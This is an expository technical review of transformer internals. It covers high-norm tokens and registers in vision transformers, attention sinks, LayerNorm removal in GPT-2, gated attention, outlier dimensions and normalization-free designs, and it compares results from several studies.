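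High-norm tokens also appeared when *DINOv3* (2025) scaled the training method to a model with 7 billion parameters, again mostly in the background of images. Adding four registers eliminated them. Changing the attention mechanism instead removed some but not all of them.

### A few neurons create them

Jiang and colleagues traced the high norms to particular neurons. In the base version of OpenCLIP, the high norms appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on the affected patches. These patches then receive unusually high attention. DINOv2-L shows the same pattern from layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

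These "register neurons" determine where the high-norm tokens appear. For each one, Jiang and colleagues copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in a heart shape. Giving the same high activations to random neurons didn't have this effect, so the direction the register neurons write in must matter.

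They then moved the activations to an extra token that started as a vector of zeros. This "test-time register" needs no training, and the model's weights stay the same. The table shows the results for DINOv2-L:

| Test | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation score (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
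| Objects located with LOST | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The model with trained registers came from a separate training run, so its slightly higher ImageNet accuracy may be due to chance. The test-time register, which requires no retraining, greatly improved object discovery without changing ImageNet accuracy, so high-norm patches seem to do little harm to classification.

The artifacts can also spread to language models that receive image tokens. *Mind the Spike* (2026) distinguishes attention sinks that start as high-norm tokens in the vision transformer from those that the language model creates itself. In one vision-language model, Jiang and colleagues found that adding a register at test time made attention maps clearer but left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

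### The same direction in every image

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, found that high-norm tokens point in almost the same direction whatever the image. Over 500 images, these tokens had an average norm of 434 in the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model, compared with 57.6 for ordinary patches. Wang and colleagues averaged the high-norm tokens within each image and found a mean angle of only 5.5 degrees between these averages.

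The direction of the high-norm tokens could be predicted from the weights alone. The prediction came from approximating each layer by a matrix, multiplying the matrices together and taking the output direction that the product amplifies most. From about layer 20 on, this was very close to the actual direction. Lowering the largest singular values of the model's weights also reduced the high norms.

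This explains the direction, but not why so few patch tokens align with it. If each layer applied the same matrix to every token, all of them would turn towards the same direction. Register neurons could explain why only a few do, because these neurons are very active on only a few patches.

It is less clear why plain patches activate these neurons. A patch of clear sky surrounded by similar patches may act like a repeated token, and repeating a token many times can produce a spike at every position in a language model. The MLPs of the largest DINOv2 model, like those of Llama 2, multiply two projections of their input, so they could amplify a particular direction just as sharply.

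A long vector can carry a lot of information even when its direction varies by only a small angle, so the nearly constant direction of high-norm tokens doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that these tokens contain essentially no information about the image. If each image's token consists of a shared part and an independent part perpendicular to it, an angle of 5.5 degrees implies that the independent part has a length of about 29, half that of an ordinary patch vector. The nearly constant direction is therefore compatible with the probe results.

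### Storage or attention sink?

A probe shows that a token contains information, but not that the model uses it. A token that attends widely could collect information about the image as a side effect. A probe on a test-time register, which starts empty, predicted the ImageNet category with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the high-norm patches.

If the model stored information in these tokens to use later, replacing their contents with a constant should hurt its performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. After every layer, they replaced each register with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in the largest model it stayed at 87.0%.

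Jiang and colleagues found the same in OpenCLIP without trained registers. Silencing the register neurons lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value. These were averages from a test-time register over 1,000 images, so they were the same for every input image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although no token had an extreme norm any more. So for this task, the model needs something constant to attend to but doesn't need it to carry information about the image.

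Both experiments measured only ImageNet classification. The class token also contains global information, so it might make up for what the registers lose. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers as well as the class token and the average patch, accuracy barely changed, so much of the registers' information may be redundant. A task that needs more detail could still depend on the registers. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) proposes using them to generate images, which would require them to contain information about the particular image.

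The attention sinks are of two kinds. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each sink's value vector in the largest DINOv2 model and checked whether the head gave every token nearly the same update. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, so attending to them added almost nothing. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast.

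In their interventions, setting the short values to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but removing a broadcast did change them. Replacing a broadcast value with one from another sink did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. This suggests that much of what a broadcast adds is the same across sinks, as we would expect from a constant bias, though some may still be specific to the image. Registers had both kinds of sink, but more of the kind that adds almost nothing.

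*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) proposes a different kind of storage, in which high-norm patches hold texture and structure while registers hold meaning. The paper used a sparse autoencoder to find features in these tokens and a vision-language model to describe the image patches where each feature was strongest. The descriptions mostly mentioned background and texture. But high-norm tokens usually occur on plain background, so the descriptions would mention background whatever the tokens contained. The proposal also conflicts with the finding that high-norm tokens are worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels.

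### What normalization contributes

In the sink account, normalization helps hide what the patch shows. Suppose a patch's original content still has a length of 57.6 and an added vector brings the total to 434. After LayerNorm, the content has only about 13% of its usual strength, compared with 3% in the language-model example. The division only shrinks the content, so a component with larger weights could still read it.

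If tokens have high norms in order to store global information, normalization is a disadvantage, because it scales down the stored content along with the rest of the vector. Image-specific content with a length of 29 makes up half the length of an ordinary patch vector but only 7% of a high-norm one. Storage therefore doesn't explain the high norm. The class token contains more global information than the high-norm patches, yet in DINOv2 with registers only the registers have extreme norms.

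Registers also develop high norms even though they have no patch to hide, so hiding the patch can't be the whole explanation either. A long vector might also keep the sink stable. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 29 turns an ordinary patch vector by 27 degrees but a high-norm one by only 4, so the keys and values that heads compute from the high-norm vector change less from layer to layer.

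Nobody seems to have tested these ideas by freezing or replacing normalization in a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues left out LayerNorm's division to simplify their prediction of the direction of high-norm tokens, but the model itself still divided by the scale.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues offers a way to test whether normalization hides a patch. Writing on an object, such as the name of another object, can make CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, misclassify it. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% of the time when Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms to the patches with writing. Covering the writing lowered the rate by about as much. If LayerNorm hides the writing, restoring the rest of each patch's vector to its usual strength after each LayerNorm division should make the attacks work again. If they still failed, something else must have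 removed the writing.

The closest evidence so far comes from language models. The first token's vector in GPT-2 is normally almost ten times as long as the others, but Baroni and colleagues found much more even lengths in their versions without LayerNorm's division. Some heads in those versions may still have favoured the first token. This fits the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that attention sinks can form without large spikes when normalization is changed. High-norm tokens in vision transformers may therefore depend on normalization more than attention sinks do.

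## What happens when normalization or attention is redesigned?

Most of the experiments so far change a trained model's activations but not its design. Changing the design is a stricter test. A mechanism that needs a variable normalization scale, or attention weights that sum to one, should disappear when that feature is removed. The resulting change in loss indicates how much the mechanism mattered, though it can be small just because the rest of the network has adapted.

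### GPT-2 with fixed divisors

Baroni and colleagues replaced GPT-2's variable normalization scales with constants one at a time, over a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Replacing them all at once damaged the models irreversibly, so the original networks rely on a scale that varies. They adapt quickly, though, with fine-tuning on at most about 1% as much text as the original training used. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) had already done this for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens.

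The table gives the loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection. The control had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

| Model | Original | Control | Fixed divisors | Cost against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

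The models without LayerNorm have a loss 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the original models, but part of that increase comes from the fine-tuning itself. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The results support only the weaker claim in the conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, that these models can reach comparable performance without it.

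Evaluation on filtered text also misses a rare but severe failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL with fixed divisors had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the increase. They contained characters missing from the fine-tuning data, such as tabs and form feeds, and the loss on single tokens reached millions of nats.

A model with a working final normalization could hardly be that wrong. Normalization gives the stream a fixed length before the gain and the unembedding are applied, which limits the gaps between logits. With a constant divisor, a stream a thousand times as long produces logits a thousand times as large. So normalization also limits how confident a model can become on unfamiliar input, without any special neuron.

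### More confident, but not only because of the neurons

In GPT-2 medium, the same three confidence neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) stand out by their weights in the original model, the control and the model with fixed divisors. But they no longer affect entropy or loss in the model with fixed divisors.

The fixed-divisor model is more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86. Its expected calibration error is 0.034. The paper prints the original's error as 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019. With that correction, the fixed-divisor model's error is about 80% higher than the original's.

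The silent neurons can't account for all of this. Ablating them in the original model lowers entropy by only about 0.09 nats, while the fixed-divisor model's entropy is 0.33 nats lower than the original's. Weaker entropy neurons might explain some of the difference, and so might the fine-tuning, because the comparison is with the original model and not with the control. In GPT-2 XL, average entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 with fixed divisors and 2.358 in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy more than fine-tuning with fixed divisors did.

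An experiment on GPT-2 small supports the same conclusion. Ablating the three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to about 2.785 nats, matching the fixed-divisor model, but the fixed-divisor model's loss was still about 0.06 nats higher. A perfectly calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy. Both models had losses above their shared entropy, so the fixed-divisor model, with the higher loss, was more overconfident.

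Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and MLP layers, which now receive inputs of varying size, may contribute less to a sensible estimate of uncertainty. When they presented *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* in 2026, they still listed finding the cause of the overconfidence as follow-up work. It would be informative to fix only the final divisor and leave the earlier ones variable, because this would disable the last layer's entropy neurons without changing the inputs to the other layers.

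Entropy neurons also matter less in the larger GPT-2 models. Baroni and colleagues found that the unembedding's singular values decline more gradually in those models, which leaves the neurons a less distinct null space to write into. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons too, and the researchers have no good explanation for that.

### The first token loses its spike but keeps most of its sinks

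In the original GPT-2 medium, an attention head in layer 3 raises the length of the first token's residual stream from about 500 to 3,600. With fixed divisors, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls much less, from 55.3% to 45.3%.

The fine-tuning procedure could have removed the spike by itself. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues added a penalty for tokens whose scale differs from the usual one:

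penalty = λ · mean of (s − ŝ)²

Here ŝ is the average scale of ordinary tokens, excluding the first token and end-of-text markers, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty directly discourages an unusual first token. Baroni and colleagues reply that the spike also disappeared in runs without the penalty. The penalty also puts little direct pressure on the middle layers, because it applies only at the final normalization, and GPT-2 has already removed most of the spike by then.

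A fixed divisor by itself discourages the spike. Normally, if the first token's vector is seven times as long as usual, it is divided by a scale about seven times as large, so later components receive an input of ordinary size. With a fixed divisor, they would receive an input about seven times as large. The spike's disappearance therefore shows that it needs normalization to be harmless, but doesn't show what else it was for.

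About four fifths of the sinks remained without the spike. By contrast, nearly all sinks vanished when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the spike from a trained LLaMA3 8B. The results may differ because LLaMA3 was not retrained after the deletion, so it could not adapt. Another possible reason is that GPT-2, unlike Llama models, adds a learned vector for each position to its input, so a head can identify the first token without the spike.

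The result is limited as evidence about sinks in general because GPT-2 medium had already learned its sinks before the fine-tuning, which lasted only 500 steps. The 30% threshold also hides changes in strength, since a head that drops from 90% to 35% still counts. Models trained from scratch with a different design avoid the first problem.

### A gate that lets a head stay quiet

If heads use sinks because their attention weights must sum to one, a head with another way to write nothing should not need them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave heads such a way. They multiplied each head's output by a gate:

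output = sigmoid(W_g x) ⊙ Σ_j a_j v_j

Here x is the current token's normalized stream, W_g is a learned matrix, a_j and v_j are the attention weights and value vectors, and the sigmoid function returns numbers between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

Qiu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. In the table, attention to the first token is averaged over heads and layers, which differs from the share of heads with a sink. Peak activation is the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

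| Gate | Attention to first token | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

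A single gate per head removes most of the sink and adds only 1.6 million parameters. In the last row, the gate can never go below one half, so it can't shut a head off, and the first token gets nearly as much attention as it does without a gate. The gate therefore replaces the sink because it can shut a head off, not because it adds parameters.

The gate on the value vectors reduces spikes much more than sinks. Because it depends on the token that a head reads from, it can suppress the first token's content but can't turn off the head for one particular query. Heads can therefore still use the sink, but the first token no longer needs a spike to suppress its content. The results fit this explanation, with the peak activation falling by 88% and attention to the first token by only 36%. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but their table shows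 that it does. Their conclusion that sinks don't require massive activations is still reasonable, although with an average peak of 125, moderate spikes may remain.

Silencing heads accounts for only part of the gain in perplexity. The gate that can't close achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement, and the gate that is the same for every input achieves roughly as much. Qiu and colleagues attribute the benefit of this second gate to added nonlinearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear, and training could have built the same factor into the head's output matrix. The gate therefore doesn't let the model compute anything new, so its benefit must come from how training proceeds or from chance differences between runs.

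Another variant in the same paper is evidence against the view that attention heads need to be able to add nothing. It applies RMSNorm to each head's output, so a head writes at nearly full strength however small its value vectors are. Perplexity still fell from 6.03 to 5.85. A head in this model can have a default output, but that output can't be close to zero, so being able to add nothing can't lower the loss much.

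Gating helps most clearly when training is difficult or texts are long. When the learning rate was doubled, the perplexity of an ungated 48-layer model rose from 7.4 to 9.2, while that of a gated one stayed at 7.3. Qiu and colleagues also extended the context limit of two models, one gated and one ungated, from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. On a test of long-text abilities at the new limit, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal. Sinks therefore seem to do little harm at the lengths a model has trained on, though they may adapt badly when the context is extended.

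### A sink that is not a token

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, keep softmax but add a learned number b to each head's competition for attention. With score z_j for token j, the weight becomes

a_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_i exp(z_i))

A learned term in the softmax denominator lets the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than one. It sets the same threshold as a first-token sink, without occupying a token or adding a value vector.

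In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared gpt-oss with three other large models. Qwen3-235B-A22B had a strong sink on the first token, where two activation coordinates exceeded 1,000. In gpt-oss, real tokens had neither sinks nor massive activations. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, had weaker sinks, and its largest activation was only 38.5.

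These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Its result agrees with Gu and colleagues' results in small models, where a learned key with an empty value took over as the attention sink.

All four models still had outlier dimensions, which are a few coordinates that are large on nearly every token. These models no longer need attention sinks, so the outlier dimensions must have another cause.

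### Outliers as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues call outlier dimensions "residual sinks" and propose that they play the same role in RMSNorm as attention sinks do in softmax. An attention sink reduces the weight on other tokens by raising the softmax denominator, and an outlier dimension shrinks the other coordinates by raising the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. The paper calls both effects "outlier-driven rescaling".

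The learned gains provide the best evidence. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 is large on nearly every token, and the gain that RMSNorm applies to it falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. Very little of the coordinate's value therefore reaches later components, but it still counts in full towards the root mean square that RMSNorm divides every coordinate by. Similarly, a sink token receives a lot of attention but has a short value vector.

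With one outlier whose gain is close to zero, and no other gain above 1, the output of RMSNorm has a root mean square of at most

√(1 − r²)

where r² is the outlier's share of the stream's squared length. An outlier with 75% of the squared length at least halves the output. This makes rescaling possible, but a model needs the outlier for it only if the share varies usefully between tokens. A constant share does nothing that smaller gains couldn't do.

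Qiu and colleagues then trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, using two replacements for the outlier. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm, so that a coordinate of modest size can dominate the scale. GatedNorm computes a gate from the normalized vector and multiplies each coordinate by it:

y′ = sigmoid(W_up swish(W_down y)) ⊙ y

They also tried limiting the stream's values directly, a method called clipping.

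| Design | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping activations at 100 ruins the standard model, but clipping them at 10 in a model with gated attention raises the loss by only 0.003 nats. Most of the harm from clipping therefore comes from disrupting attention. The effect left to attribute to the outlier dimensions is so small that it might disappear in repeated runs.

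Clipping may also leave the effect of outliers intact, because it limits the absolute size of activations, while rescaling by RMSNorm depends only on their relative size. With a limit of 10, an outlier could still be a thousand times as large as its neighbours if they shrank to 0.01. The peak activation alone doesn't reveal this ratio.

PreAffine moves the outlier into a learned multiplier instead of removing it. One multiplier reached 7.19, while the gain after RMSNorm for the same coordinate was only 0.06. With GatedNorm, the most extreme gain was 0.73, so training no longer produced a coordinate that had to be suppressed after normalization.

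A variant of GatedNorm with one gate value for the whole vector is the closest substitute for normalization's scale, which also multiplies every coordinate by the same number. This variant reduced the outliers about as much as the full version did, but its loss stayed close to the baseline. A single number therefore seems enough to replace the outliers' function, while the full version's improvement in loss comes from adjusting coordinates separately.

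In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, and PreAffine raised it to 53.0. More than a third of GatedNorm's gain comes from a single mathematics test. The designs differed more when Qiu and colleagues stored weights and activations in four bits. GatedNorm's average then fell by 1.4 points, the baseline's by 1.8 and PreAffine's by 3.2, even though PreAffine had halved the stream's peak activation. PreAffine's larger drop would be expected if it had only moved the large values elsewhere.

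### Normalization without a shared scale

Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) proposes as a replacement for normalization layers, removes the shared scale altogether:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The parameter α is learned. Tanh keeps small values almost proportional to their inputs and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. It acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one can't shrink the others, and an entropy neuron in such a model would have no common divisor to increase.

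The outlier-driven rescaling hypothesis predicts that outliers should shrink here and that the model should suffer. Both happened in the 2-billion-parameter models:

| Design | Learning rate | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DyT | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| DyT and gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| DyT, gated attention and a gate after DyT | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

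The loss with DyT alone is 0.25 nats higher than the baseline's. The paper gives 0.259, which is the difference from the gated baseline. DyT diverged at all the higher learning rates that Qiu and colleagues tried, so they trained this model at less than an eighth of the baseline's learning rate, and part of the gap may reflect slower training. With gates in both places, DyT comes within 0.02 nats of the matching RMSNorm model. The gate after DyT is computed from the whole vector, so it lets coordinates influence one another again, as they could before DyT replaced RMSNorm.

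Other results are more favorable to designs without a shared scale. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that DyT can match normalization, and that Derf, a similar function based on the Gaussian distribution, outperforms LayerNorm and RMSNorm on images, speech and DNA. Results in these domains don't show whether large language models need the rescaling, but they suggest that not all transformers do.

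DyT's instability has another possible explanation. The blog post *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical* argues that, at the start of training, gradients in a deep network grow much faster from the last layer to the first with functions like DyT than with LayerNorm. A model could then diverge at high learning rates even if it had no use for outliers. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes another coordinate-by-coordinate function that treats outliers more as normalization does. Comparing this function with DyT in a language model could help tell the explanations apart, because neither has a shared scale and they would differ only in how they treat large values.

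The final normalization may be harder to replace than the others. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) gradually turns normalization layers into fixed linear maps during training, and the resulting models match ordinary ones. By default, it keeps the final normalization to anchor the size of the logits. This is also the only normalization that entropy neurons in the last layer need.

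### Avoidable artifact or necessary function?

He, Noci and colleagues found that a different design can avoid most outliers without raising perplexity, which suggests that outliers are artifacts. Qiu and colleagues see them as serving a necessary function that a gate can perform instead. The gating experiments largely resolve this disagreement for massive activations and first-token sinks. In ordinary softmax attention, these help heads add little to the output, but they are unnecessary and mostly disappear when heads have another way to do so.

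The case that outlier dimensions act through normalization is weaker. A gain of 0.004 is hard to explain unless the coordinate matters mainly through its effect on the normalization scale, so Qiu and colleagues are probably right about how it acts in their models. The small gain is also strong evidence that models use normalization to compute outside the last layer. But Macocco and colleagues found outliers in other models whose values directly raise the logits of common words, so this explanation can't apply to every outlier dimension.

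The GPT-2 models with fixed divisors lost all token-by-token rescaling through normalization, including any that outliers provided, yet their loss was less than 0.07 nats higher than the control's. If rescaling is essential, it is therefore more likely to be essential for training than for the finished model's predictions. The divergence under clipping and the low learning rates that DyT requires are consistent with this, though Qiu and colleagues leave open why training should need rescaling. However, GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and loss might increase more in a current RMSNorm model with strong outlier dimensions. Baroni and colleagues began the same procedure on Pythia but did not finish it.
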